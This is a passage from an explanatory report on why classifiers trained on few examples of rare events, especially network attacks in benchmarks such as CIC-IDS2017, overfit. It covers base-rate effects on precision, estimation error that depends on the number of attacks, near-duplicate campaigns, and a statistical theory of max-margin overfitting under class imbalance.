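# Overfitting in classifiers trained on few examples of rare events: evidence from security and anomaly detection

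## Detecting rare attacks with a trained classifier

Overfitting occurs when a statistical model fits details of its training data that do not recur in new data. It is a particular problem for classifiers that detect rare events, such as network attacks, payment fraud or defective parts on a production line, because their training data usually contain many ordinary examples and very few rare events. A classifier can score almost perfectly on a benchmark by recognising the particular attacks in its training data, but miss new kinds of attack.

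Much of the evidence comes from network intrusion detection, the automated search for attacks in the traffic of a computer network. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026), most studies in this field use flow records. A flow record is a row of summary statistics for one network connection, such as its duration and the sizes and timing of its packets. The detector has to use these statistics to tell attacks from ordinary use. *CIC IDS2017* (Fraunhofer FKIE) reproduces several flow records. In one, from an attempt to guess passwords on a website, the connection lasted 5.2 seconds, with seven packets in each direction, 1,022 bytes sent and 2,321 received. A harmless web connection from the same morning lasted 0.26 seconds, with four packets in each direction, 207 bytes sent and 1,709 received.

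### Three ways to detect an attack

The oldest commercial approach relies on signatures. An analyst studies a known attack and writes a rule that matches it, and the system checks all traffic against these rules. Snort and Suricata, two widely used programs, work this way. Signature systems need no training data. Campos describes them as accurate on known threats but unable to detect new attacks, and says they need frequent updates.

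An anomaly detector needs only normal traffic for training. It models that traffic and flags whatever departs from it. An autoencoder, for example, is a neural network that compresses each record and then reconstructs it. After training on normal records, it reconstructs similar ones well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unusual record. This method can in principle catch attacks that nobody has described, but much unusual traffic is harmless, and the model learns to treat any attacks left in its training data as normal.

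A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of normal and attack records to give each new record a score, and an operator chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A common choice of classifier is the random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. Reliable labels are hard to obtain. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, notes that even experts can struggle to tell whether a record is malicious, and that detection tools may disagree.

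### Memorising, generalising and two kinds of rarity

A classifier memorises a training example when it classifies that example correctly but would get it wrong if retrained without it. It generalises when it correctly classifies examples outside the training set.

A classifier trained to detect attacks can generalise to different degrees. An attack family is a group of attacks that work in the same way, such as password guessing or denial of service (flooding a server until it can no longer answer its users). A campaign is one run of an attack, and it can produce thousands of nearly identical flow records. A classifier may recognise further records from a campaign in its training data but fail on a later campaign of the same family. It may also handle new campaigns but fail on a family with no examples in the training data, which many papers call a zero-day attack. The usual statistical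 guarantees don't cover these harder cases, because they require independent examples and future data from the same distribution as the training data. Goldschmidt and Chudá explain why network traffic meets neither condition. It is therefore debatable whether every failure on an unseen family is overfitting, since the classifier may have learned the known families perfectly well. But a classifier that fits the known families too narrowly will also fail on a new one, and a test containing only known families will not reveal this problem.

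Descriptions of rare-event data often conflate the imbalance ratio with the absolute number of rare examples. The imbalance ratio is the number of normal examples for each rare one, which here is an attack. A dataset with 1,000,000 normal records and 10,000 attacks has a ratio of 100 to 1, and so does one with 1,000 normal records and 10 attacks. The first may contain enough attacks to show how they vary, but ten attacks can hardly do so, however many normal records there are. Deleting 90% of the normal records from either dataset would improve its ratio to 10 to 1 but add no information about attacks.

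### Measuring a detector

Each decision has one of four outcomes. The detector flags an attack (a true positive, TP) or misses it (a false negative, FN); it flags a normal record (a false positive, FP) or passes it (a true negative, TN). Three measures follow:

- detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that the detector flags, also known as recall or true-positive rate
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of normal records that the detector flags
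- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real attacks

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless when attacks are rare. With ten attacks in a million records, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.999% accurate.

Lowering the alarm threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one against the other over every threshold, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random normal record. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, it gives weight to thresholds at which the alarms would overwhelm any operator.

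### The base rate

Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows a day and 10 of them are attacks. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 9 of the attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 normal flows, producing about 10,000 false alarms. Precision is then about 0.09%, so an analyst who opens alarms at random finds one attack in roughly 1,100 alarms. Raising the detection rate to 100% adds one true alarm a day but doesn't reduce the false ones. At a 90% detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million for half the alarms to be real.

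The argument is due to Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy in the title is the human habit of ignoring how rare a condition is when judging a positive test for it. If π is the share of events that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

When π is tiny, the term with F dominates the denominator. Axelsson's example is a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and perfect detection, two thirds of alarms are real. If the detection rate drops to 70%, 58% of alarms are still real. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson compared published results with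 the target false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Every anomaly detector had a rate at least ten times the target, while the best signature-based system came close to it.

The exact figures depend on what counts as one event. Axelsson treated ten audit records as a unit and acknowledged that this was a simplification. A password-guessing campaign that produces thousands of flows gives a detector thousands of chances to raise one useful alarm, so a modest detection rate per flow may be good enough. The same rate is more likely to miss an intrusion that produces only a few flows.

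How many false alarms people will tolerate is less certain than the arithmetic. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of power station and factory operators, which suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. *ConCap* (2025), a paper on generating test traffic, describes modern security operations centres as overwhelmed with false alarms. However, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) cites Kokulu and colleagues (2019), who argued that false positives did not significantly affect the operations they considered. Researchers still commit the base-rate fallacy. In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found the fallacy in 10% of them and unsuitable performance measures in 33%.

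AUROC does not depend on the base rate of attacks, so a detector can have a good AUROC and very poor precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from outside network security, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch about 80% of them, the detector produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

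A low base rate also makes unfamiliar attacks harder to catch, because an operator who wants few false alarms must set the threshold above nearly all normal traffic. If every attack of some new family scores higher than 95% of normal records but lower than the other 5%, the AUROC is 0.95, yet at a 1% false-positive rate the detector catches none of them. A real detector came close to this in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026). Zaro trained XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees in sequence, on data without any port scans (probes of a machine for open services). On the port scans in the test data, the model's AUROC was 0.949, but at a 1% false-positive rate it detected only 10% of them. Even that false-positive rate is a thousand times Axelsson's target.

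### Similarity and novelty

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why network operators made so little use of machine-learning anomaly detectors after many years of research. They begin their answer by noting that machine learning is good at finding more of what its training data already contain. For example, an online shop recommends a book because customers with similar purchases bought it. A spam filter classifies each new message by whether it more closely resembles a large collection of spam or a large collection of ordinary mail.

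Intrusion detection systems are often meant to find attacks of which nobody has an example, so they have to learn from normal traffic alone and treat everything unlike it as hostile. That inference is safe only under a closed-world assumption, that the training data cover all normal behaviour. Network traffic varies too much from hour to hour and between organisations for this to hold. Mistakes also do more harm than a poor book recommendation would, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a single missed attack can compromise a network. Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning was better suited to finding variations of known attacks, where the system can train on examples of the attack as well as normal traffic.

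Some experts have taken a more hopeful view. UCI's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, the task description for a 1999 detection contest, reports that some experts believed most novel attacks are variants of known ones, and that what identifies the known attacks can be enough to catch the variants. The disagreement is therefore partly empirical, since it depends on how much new attack families differ from old ones in the features that a detector measures. Axelsson reported that in early tests for the US defence research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks. However, those detectors used signatures, so the result is weak evidence about trained classifiers.

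Goldschmidt and Chudá judged that most of the difficulties Sommer and Paxson had described fifteen years earlier still hold back research and deployment. In the early 2020s, only a fraction of network monitoring and threat detection teams relied on machine learning.

### The benchmark CIC-IDS2017 and its predecessors

KDD Cup 99, the dataset for the 1999 contest, has about five million training records from a simulated US Air Force network. It has 24 attack types in the training data and 14 more that appear only in the test data. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (2009), found that 78% of the training records were duplicates and that only 262,178 of the 3,925,650 attack records were distinct. They also trained 21 simple classifiers on small samples, and all 21 agreed on the correct label for about 98% of the training records. Their replacement,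 NSL-KDD, drops the duplicates and samples more heavily from the records that some of the classifiers got wrong.

Much recent work uses CIC-IDS2017. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, its makers recorded a purpose-built network for five days, from Monday 3 July to Friday 7 July 2017. Software imitated the behaviour of 25 users to create the normal, or benign, traffic. Monday has no attacks; on the other days the makers launched them on a timetable, mostly from a single attacking machine. They then computed more than 80 features for each flow. The original release contains errors in how it builds and labels flows, and later researchers published corrected versions. Zaro took one of these, removed duplicates and the few ambiguous records, and was left with 1,715,197 flows:

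| Family | What the attacker does | Distinct flows | Benign flows per attack flow |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Benign | – | 1,432,904 | – |
| Denial of service | Overloads a server from one machine | 171,634 | 8 |
| Distributed denial of service | Overloads a server from several machines | 95,144 | 15 |
| Port scan | Probes a machine for open services | 7,695 | 186 |
| Brute force | Guesses passwords for file transfer and remote login | 6,933 | 207 |
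| Botnet | Controls infected machines remotely | 736 | 1,947 |
| Web attack | Guesses website passwords or injects hostile code | 104 | 13,778 |
| Infiltration | Enters through a malicious file and scans from inside | 36 | 39,803 |
| Heartbleed | Reads a server's memory through a flaw in encryption software | 11 | 130,264 |

The two denial-of-service families make up 95% of the attack flows, so the overall detection rate on this dataset mostly reflects how well a classifier detects those two families. Missing every web attack, infiltration and Heartbleed flow would lower the overall rate by about 0.05 percentage points. Attacks are also far more common in the dataset than on a working network, with about five benign flows for each attack flow. At that ratio, the detector from the base-rate example, with its 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate, would have a precision of about 95%,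 compared with 0.09% on the network with ten attacks a day.

Published results on CIC-IDS2017 are high. Campos lists several studies that report accuracy, or precision and recall, of at least 99%, and contrasts these with the fact that organisations often take weeks or months to discover real intrusions. For the smallest attack families, even the flow counts overstate how much variety the data contains. All 11 Heartbleed flows come from one attack on one server, which the dataset's makers ran between 15:12 and 15:32 on a Wednesday, so they show little more about how Heartbleed attacks vary than a single example would.

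## How the number of rare examples limits learning and measurement

When attacks are rare, how accurately a classifier can learn to recognise them depends mainly on the number of attacks in its training data, and very little on the total number of records. The number of attacks in the test data likewise limits how well anyone can measure the detector's performance. The 11 Heartbleed flows in CIC-IDS2017 are an extreme example of this scarcity.

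Statisticians have worked out the first limit most fully for logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a fitted weight and adds up the results. If p is the probability that a record is an attack, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the features, each β is the weight of one feature, and the intercept α reflects how rare attacks are overall.

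### Estimation error and the number of attacks

In *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, Wang (2020) proved that when events such as attacks grow in number but make up an ever smaller share of the data, the variance of the estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/n₁, where n₁ is the number of events. In ordinary problems it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the total number of records. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it falls as 1/√n₁. Fifty attacks among 100,000 flows therefore give roughly as accurate estimates as 50 among 10,000,000, and halving the error takes about 200 attacks.

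*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) gives the standard variance formula, in which each record adds information in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the record's probability of being an attack. When attacks are rare, 1 − p is close to 1 for nearly every record, so these contributions add up to roughly the sum of the probabilities, which is the expected number of attacks. Ten million flows with an average attack probability of 5 in a million contribute a total of about 50, the same as 100,000 flows with an average probability of 5 in 10,000.

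Wang checked the result by simulation, using one feature with a true weight of 1. From the smallest setting to the largest, the dataset grew from 1,000 to 1,000,000 records, while the average number of events rose from 20 to 160. The mean squared error of the estimated weight fell from about 0.061 to 0.0068, or by a factor of about nine. This is close to the eightfold rise in events and far smaller than the thousandfold rise in records.

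The proof assumes that records are independent, that the model is correctly specified, and that events stay improbable whatever the features are. In Wang's example, phoning while driving may make an accident more likely without making it probable. Some network attacks are different because their flows look like nothing in normal traffic. If some weighted sum of the features separates every attack in the training data from every normal record, ordinary logistic regression has no finite solution. The theory therefore applies better to attacks that resemble normal traffic than to conspicuous ones.

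*Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) proves the same 1/n₁ rate for models that replace logistic regression's weighted sum with a smooth nonlinear function, such as a neural network. The proof keeps the number of parameters fixed while the number of events grows, so it doesn't cover a large network trained on 50 attacks.

*Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin, 2023) bounds the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates on the rare and common classes. It compares the classifier that does best on the training data with the best classifier of the same type. The gap between their balanced errors is at most about √(v/(nπ)), leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of training records, π is the share of attacks, nπ is the expected number of attacks,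 and v measures how flexible the classifier is. Earlier bounds shrank as 1/(π√n). For a million records with 100 attacks, that expression equals 10, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1, while 1/√(nπ) equals 0.1. A classifier may do much better than the bound guarantees, but a more flexible classifier needs more attacks to get the same guarantee.

*Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) tested 14 detectors on synthetic data, varying the numbers of healthy and faulty examples separately. Adding faulty examples often made a large difference to performance, while adding healthy ones rarely made a statistically significant difference. On a problem with ten features, XGBoost trained on 1,000 examples, 5 of them faulty, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.74 in 95% of runs. With 10,000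 examples, 50 of them faulty, the range was 0.92 to 0.95, although the imbalance ratio was the same. Detectors trained on healthy data alone gave the best results until about 20 to 50 faulty examples were available.

### Discarding normal records and duplicating attacks

If the number of attacks determines the error, most of the normal records should be dispensable. A simpler problem illustrates this. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the difference in average packet size between attacks and normal traffic, and packet sizes vary equally in both. The variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ is the number of attacks and n₀ is the number of normal records. With 50 attacks and 10,000,000 normal records, the sum is 0.02. Keeping only 250 normal records, or five per attack, raises the sum to 0.024, so the variance increases by only 20%. Keeping only 50 doubles it, to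 0.04.

Wang proved that, for logistic regression, discarding normal records at random does not reduce accuracy in the limit of large datasets, as long as the remaining ones far outnumber the rare events. In a simulation with 100,000 records and about 400 rare events, keeping roughly as many normal records as rare events clearly increased the error. Keeping more than a tenth of the normal records gave almost the same accuracy as keeping them all.

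King and Zeng advise collecting every event but seldom more than two to five times as many non-events, unless non-events cost nothing to collect. Their dataset on wars has 303,814 records, each describing a pair of countries in one year, and only 1,042 describe a pair at war. They judged that deleting nearly 300,000 of the non-events would have only a minor effect on the conclusions. Li, Zhu and Wang (2023), in *Distributed Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, add that more non-events can still make the estimates somewhat more accurate, though they don't change the rate at which the error falls.

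Duplicating the attacks adds no information, and it can make the estimates worse. Wang analysed a scheme that uses each event a random number of times, on average 1 + λ times, and then adjusts the weights to compensate. This multiplies the variance by

1 + λ/(1 + λ)².

The variance rises most, by 25%, when λ = 1 and each event appears twice on average. It rises because chance gives some events more copies than others, and so more influence on the fit. Copying every event equally often, with the same adjustment, would not change the estimates. Copying 50 attacks a hundred times adds no new attacks to learn from, though resampling may still help for other reasons, for example by stopping a classifier from ignoring the rare class.

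### Bias in small samples

Few events also push the estimates in a predictable direction. King and Zeng showed that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events. For a simple case with one feature whose weight is already known, they give a rough approximation for the bias in the intercept:

bias in α ≈ (π − 0.5) / (nπ(1 − π)).

When π is small, the bias in the intercept is close to −1/(2nπ), or minus one divided by twice the number of events. With five attacks, the intercept is too low by about 0.1, which makes the estimated probabilities about 10% too small. This bias depends on the number of attacks rather than the size of the dataset, so it is the same for five attacks in 10,000 records as for five in a million.

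The effect can be larger when the weights also have to be estimated. In one simulation, King and Zeng generated 20,000 records, of which about 30 (0.15%) were events. They estimated how many times as likely an event was at a high value of the feature as at a low one. The estimates from ordinary logistic regression and from their corrected method, which also allows for uncertainty in the weights, differed by 53.5% on average.

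When training data contains many normal records and few attacks, a classifier tends to be biased toward labeling attacks as normal. If normal records mostly have low values of a feature and attacks mostly have high values, thousands of normal records show precisely how high normal values go, but a handful of attacks shows very little about how low attack values go. The lowest value in a small sample of attacks is usually higher than the true lower limit for attacks. A boundary that separates the two groups well in the training data therefore tends to be too high, and attacks that resemble normal traffic fall below it.

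Suppose an operator sets an alarm threshold by holding back five attacks from training, scoring them, and using the lowest score. The next attack is equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking, so it has a one-in-six chance of scoring below all five and going undetected. With 50 attacks held back, the chance is one in 51.

Bias in the intercept alone is less serious for a detector, because it shifts every score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. An operator who sets the threshold from normal traffic would see no difference. *Estimating logit models with small samples* reports that penalised maximum likelihood (which pulls the estimates away from extreme values) has a smaller bias and a smaller variance than the usual method, with substantial gains at 50 observations. But no statistical correction can supply information about kinds of attack that are missing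 from the sample.

### Near copies and the effective number of attacks

All of these results count independent attacks, but the near-identical flows of one campaign are far from independent. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for such clusters. Suppose the data contain n attack flows in campaigns of m flows each, and any two flows from the same campaign have correlation r. A campaign's flows have a sum with variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ², where σ² is the variance of a single flow. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the campaign's average, σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/m. Averaging over all n/m campaigns gives σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/n. This is the variance that a smaller number of independent flows would produce:

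effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

For 1,000 flows from 10 campaigns with r = 0.9, the effective number is 1,000/90.1, or about 11. A researcher who treated the flows as independent would underestimate the typical error by a factor of about 9.5. Recording each campaign for ten times as long would give 10,000 flows, but the effective number would still be about 11. Recording ten more campaigns would double it to about 22.

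The effective number of flows depends on r, the correlation between flows from the same campaign, which differs between features. At r = 0.1, 1,000 flows from ten campaigns of equal length count as about 92 independent flows. Real campaigns vary in length, and ten are too few to estimate r well. But when the flows within a campaign are very similar, the effective number is much closer to the number of campaigns than to the number of flows. If the 6,933 brute-force flows in CIC-IDS2017 came from a single run against each of the two services attacked, and r were 0.9, their effective number would be about two.

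### Subtypes and small disjuncts

A rare class also tends to contain several subtypes, so each has even fewer examples. The web attacks in CIC-IDS2017 include both password guessing and the injection of hostile code, so a classifier has to learn at least two different patterns from 104 flows. If 50 independent attacks divide equally into five subtypes, each subtype has ten examples, and estimates for one subtype have errors more than twice as large as estimates based on all 50. A subtype that makes up 2% of attacks has a 36% chance of being missing from a random sample of 50, and a 2% chance of being missing from a sample of 200.

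A large supply of normal records doesn't help to separate the subtypes. *Infinitely imbalanced logistic regression* (Owen, 2007) shows that when the set of rare examples is fixed and the number of common ones grows without limit, the feature weights in logistic regression approach a limit that depends on the rare examples only through their average. If half the attacks are very short connections and half are very long ones, their average is a connection of medium length, which may be normal.

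More flexible classifiers can learn a separate rule for each subtype, but then each rule rests on few examples. Researchers call such a rule a disjunct, because the classifier flags a record if it satisfies the first rule *or* the second *or* any other. A small disjunct covers only a few training examples. *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts* (Holte, Acker and Porter, 1989) drew attention to these rules, and later work on many datasets has confirmed that small disjuncts have much higher error rates than large ones. *Small Disjuncts*, a summary of this research, cites an example from Weiss and Hirsh (2000), who ran the decision-tree program C4.5 on a dataset of votes in the US Congress. The smallest disjuncts together covered 20% of the correctly classified test examples but more than 90% of the errors.

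The voting data don't cover rare events, so this figure can't be applied directly to attacks. But the problem is likely to be worse with a rare class, where even the larger subtypes may have few examples. A rule that covers three attacks may describe a real subtype or a coincidence, and three examples are too few to tell which. Deleting all the small rules doesn't solve this, because some describe real but uncommon cases.

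### How many attacks a test needs

The same shortage affects the test data. Suppose a detector catches all three attacks in a test, as can happen with Heartbleed. If the true detection rate is D and the attacks are independent, the chance of this result is D³. A detector with a true rate of 50% would catch all three one time in eight. The usual one-sided 95% bound excludes only rates that would produce the result less than 5% of the time, so the lower bound is the cube root of 0.05, or 37%. In general, n detections out of n give a lower bound of 0.05^(1/n), which is 74% for ten out of ten. If the detector misses two of the ten, the bound falls to 49%.

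The calculation can also run the other way, to find how many independent attacks a test needs before it can establish a given rate:

| Detection rate to establish, with 95% confidence | Test attacks needed if the detector misses none | Test attacks needed if it misses one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers apply to each attack family separately if the aim is to measure detection of each one. Even if all 11 Heartbleed flows went into the test and were independent, catching every one would show only that the detection rate is at least 76%. For a detector that catches about 80% of attacks, measuring the rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 attacks, and to within 5 points takes about 250.

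Near copies reduce the effective number of examples here too. The 11 Heartbleed flows all belong to one attack, so they are closer to one trial than to 11, and one success in one trial is compatible with a true detection rate of 5%.

False-positive rates are much easier to measure because normal records are plentiful. If a detector raises no alarm on n independent normal records, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. Confirming Axelsson's target of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 normal records without a false alarm. Normal records also help to set the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 normal records has on average one record above the threshold, while a sample of 10,000,000 has 100. The larger sample gives a far more reliable threshold, even if it hardly improves the estimated weights.

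Having few attacks also makes it harder to choose between detectors, because the highest score may be due to luck. Wheat and colleagues measured this effect by choosing the best of their 14 detectors on validation data, as a developer would. They then tested it on about 20,000 new faulty examples and as many healthy ones, using a simulation because nothing else could supply so many faults. In their two-feature problem with five faulty training examples, each round of validation had just one fault to detect. In 95% of runs, the chosen detector's AUROC on the new data was between 48 percentage points below its validation score and 2 points above it. With 50 faulty examples, the range narrowed to between 4 points below and 1 point above.

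## Why a flexible classifier memorises the rare class

A flexible classifier can get every training example right, including the rare ones, and still miss many rare cases in new data. Wang's results and those of King and Zeng cover models with few features and many records. When there are about as many features as records, a classifier can reach zero training error partly by fitting accidental differences between records, and most of the resulting errors on new data are on the rare class. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, explain why by solving a simplified version of the problem exactly.

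### A model with two Gaussian classes

Each record in the model has d numerical features. Records of the common class form a Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Records of the rare class form an identical cloud around a different centre. The signal strength m is half the distance between the two centres, π is the share of rare records, and n is the number of training records.

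The classifier is linear, like logistic regression. It computes a weighted sum of a record's features plus an offset b, and labels the record as rare if the total is positive. Lyu and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at 1 and study the max-margin classifier, also known as the hard-margin support vector machine. This classifier puts every training record on the correct side of its boundary and keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest one. The distance to that nearest record is the margin, κ.

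The results also apply to logistic regression. When a boundary can separate the training data perfectly, its weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier. The final layer of a neural network usually has the same linear form, with the outputs of the earlier layers as its features.

### Why the training data become separable

A linear classifier with d features has d weights to adjust. If there are no more records than features, it can usually give each training record any score at all, so it can fit even random labels. Perfect separation often remains possible with more records than features, up to a limit that Lyu and colleagues derive. When n and d are both large, the training data are almost certainly separable if n/d is below

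max over ρ and b of (1 − ρ²) / E[(G − ρm − bY)₊²]

and almost certainly not separable if n/d is above it. Here G is a random number from a standard normal distribution, Y is 1 for a rare record and −1 for a common one, E denotes the average over G and Y, and the subscript plus replaces negative values with zero. The number ρ measures how closely the weights line up with the true direction from one centre to the other. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

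When m is 0, the two classes are identical and the labels are pure noise. A linear classifier can still separate the classes perfectly up to a limit of 2 records per feature if they are equally large, or about 19 if the rare class makes up 1% of the data. With 80 features, roughly the number in CIC-IDS2017, it could therefore perfectly separate about 15 records from about 1,500 others that do not systematically differ from them. Imbalance makes this easier because the offset alone puts nearly all the common records on the correct side, leaving the weights free to fit the few rare ones. A real difference between the classes raises the limit further.

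Flow features are neither Gaussian nor independent, so these numbers are only a rough guide to network data. Zaro's cleaned version of CIC-IDS2017 also has more than 20,000 flows per feature, which makes a linear classifier much less able to fit noise. But it has only 11 Heartbleed flows, far fewer than its number of features, and a neural network or a set of deep decision trees can in effect create many more features from the original ones.

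### How training pushes scores to the margin

The weights of a max-margin classifier are a sum of its training records, each multiplied by a non-negative number, with rare records added and common ones subtracted. When the classifier scores a training record with a positive multiplier, the score therefore includes that multiplier times the sum of the squares of the record's d features. This term always moves the score towards the correct side, and the sum of squares is large when there are many features. A new record isn't part of the weights, so its score has no such term.

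Lyu and colleagues calculate the size of the push. Let s = ρm be the learned signal, which is the part of the true signal that the weights have captured. The distance of a new record from the boundary, counted as positive on the correct side, is

- s + b + G for a rare record
- s − b + G for a common record.

For a training record, the distance is the larger of κ and the same expression. A record that would have been beyond the margin κ keeps its score, while one that would have fallen short, even far on the wrong side, ends up exactly at the margin. The training scores of each class therefore follow a bell curve with all values below κ moved to a spike at κ, while scores on new data follow the whole curve.

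The total pushing has a limit, which Lyu and colleagues call an "overfitting budget". The squared push, averaged over all training records, is at most (1 − ρ²)d/n, so more distortion is possible when there are more features relative to the number of records. Both classes share this budget, and pushing a rare class uses little of it. If 1% of the records are rare, moving all of them by 3 units adds 0.09 to the average squared push, while moving all the common records by 3 units would add 8.91.

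The offset determines how the classifier divides its budget between the two classes. When the boundary shifts towards the rare class, common records need less push and rare records need more. The margin is widest when both classes receive the same total push, because otherwise a small shift would free some of the budget to widen it. If a fraction π of the records is rare, the average rare record therefore receives (1 − π)/π times as much push as the average common one. This ratio is 5.7 when 15% of records are rare and 99 when 1% are. The boundary ends up close to the centre of the rare class, so many new rare records fall on the wrong side.

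### The simulation and three real datasets

Lyu and colleagues simulated 10,000 records with 4,000 features, of which 15% were rare, and a signal strength of 1.75. The classifier separated the training data perfectly. Scores on new data followed the two bell curves that the theory predicts, and more than half of the rare class's curve lay below the margin, in the part that training had squashed. Solving the theory's equations for this simulation gives the following values:

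| | Rare class | Common class |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of all records | 15% | 85% |
| Share of the overfitting budget used | 60% | 40% |
| Training records pushed to the margin | 61% | 18% |
| Error on training records | 0% | 0% |
| Error on new records | 25% | 3% |

The same pattern appeared in real data. For each dataset, Lyu and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to an imbalanced sample:

| Data | Task | Records | Features | Rare share |
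|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gene activity in single cells | Tell apart two types of immune cell | 953 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Photographs | Tell deer from dogs | 555 | 512 | 10% |
| Film reviews | Tell negative from positive reviews | 6,377 | 768 | 2% |

The features for the photographs and reviews came from neural networks that other researchers had already trained. In all three cases the data were separable, two squashed bell curves fitted the training scores, and accuracy on new data was worse for the rare class. The film reviews had about eight records per feature, well above the limit of 2 for random labels split evenly between the classes. But when only 2% of records are rare, the formula gives a limit of about 11, even for random labels.

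The squashed curves also appear in these datasets, so they are not limited to Gaussian data. The datasets are weaker evidence about attacks, because each rare class was a random sample from one fairly uniform category. A rare class containing several attack families would form several clouds of points instead of one, and the theory doesn't cover that case.

### Error rates on new data

The distances above lead directly to the error rates. A new rare record falls on the wrong side when s + b + G is negative. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x, the error rates are

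- rare class: Φ(−s − b)
- common class: Φ(−s + b).

With s = 1.2 and b = −0.8, the classifier makes no errors on its training data, but it misses Φ(−0.4) = 34% of new rare cases and misclassifies Φ(−2.0) = 2.3% of new common ones. If 1% of new records belong to the rare class, its accuracy on them all is 97.4%.

The two errors have different causes. The offset is too low, and Lyu and colleagues analyse a way to shift it. With an offset of zero, both error rates would be Φ(−1.2), or about 12%. But the weights also capture only part of the true signal, and shifting the boundary does not change s.

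The loss of signal matters more to an operator who sets the alarm threshold from normal traffic, because this threshold replaces the offset. A classifier with s = 1.2 detects 53% of the rare class at a 1% false-positive rate, and 3% at Axelsson's target of 1 in 100,000. In the simulation with 4,000 features, a classifier using the true direction between the centres would detect 88% of rare cases at a 1% false-positive rate, while one using the learned weights detects about 58%. Overfitting has therefore worsened the ranking of records as well as misplacing the boundary.

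Lyu and colleagues also prove that, without any shift, the error on the rare class rises as the rare class's share falls, as the signal weakens, or as the number of records per feature falls. In simulations with 100 records and 200 features, as the rare class's share shrank, the error on the rare class approached 100% and the error on the common class approached zero.

### Three regimes of signal strength

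Another of their theorems concerns severe imbalance, where the rare class becomes a vanishing share of the data as the number of features grows. It also holds for many distributions other than the Gaussian. The outcome depends on how the squared signal m² compares with r, the number of features per rare training example:

| Signal | Condition | Result for very large d |
|---|---|---|
| High | r is far below m² | Both error rates approach zero without any adjustment |
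| Moderate | r is far above m² but far below m⁴ | The unadjusted classifier misses almost every rare case; a suitable shift of the boundary brings both error rates close to zero |
| Low | r is far above m⁴ | No shift of the boundary does better than random guessing |

A rough argument explains the two limits. Suppose the classifier learns its direction from the average of the rare training examples. That average contains the true signal, with squared length m², and a random error with squared length of about r. The random error came from the training examples, so it raises their scores by about r. The classifier puts its boundary roughly halfway between the training scores of the two classes. The random error is unrelated to any new rare case, so a new case scores only about m² and falls short of the boundary when r is much larger than m².

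Lowering the boundary can solve this problem as long as m² stands out from the random spread of new scores. In the moderate and low regimes, this spread is about √r, so the signal disappears once r exceeds m⁴.

Lyu and colleagues simulated these regimes with 2,000 features and about 4,300 records. For those settings, the theorem predicts transitions at about 205 and 21 rare examples. The classifier needs no adjustment if it has more than 205, and no adjustment helps if it has fewer than 21. These numbers are approximate because the theorem describes only the limit of very large d.

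### Measuring how much a classifier memorises

The theory describes whole classes, but researchers can also measure memorisation one example at a time. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines the memorisation score of training example i as

mem(i) = P(the classifier gets i right after training with i) − P(it gets i right after training without i).

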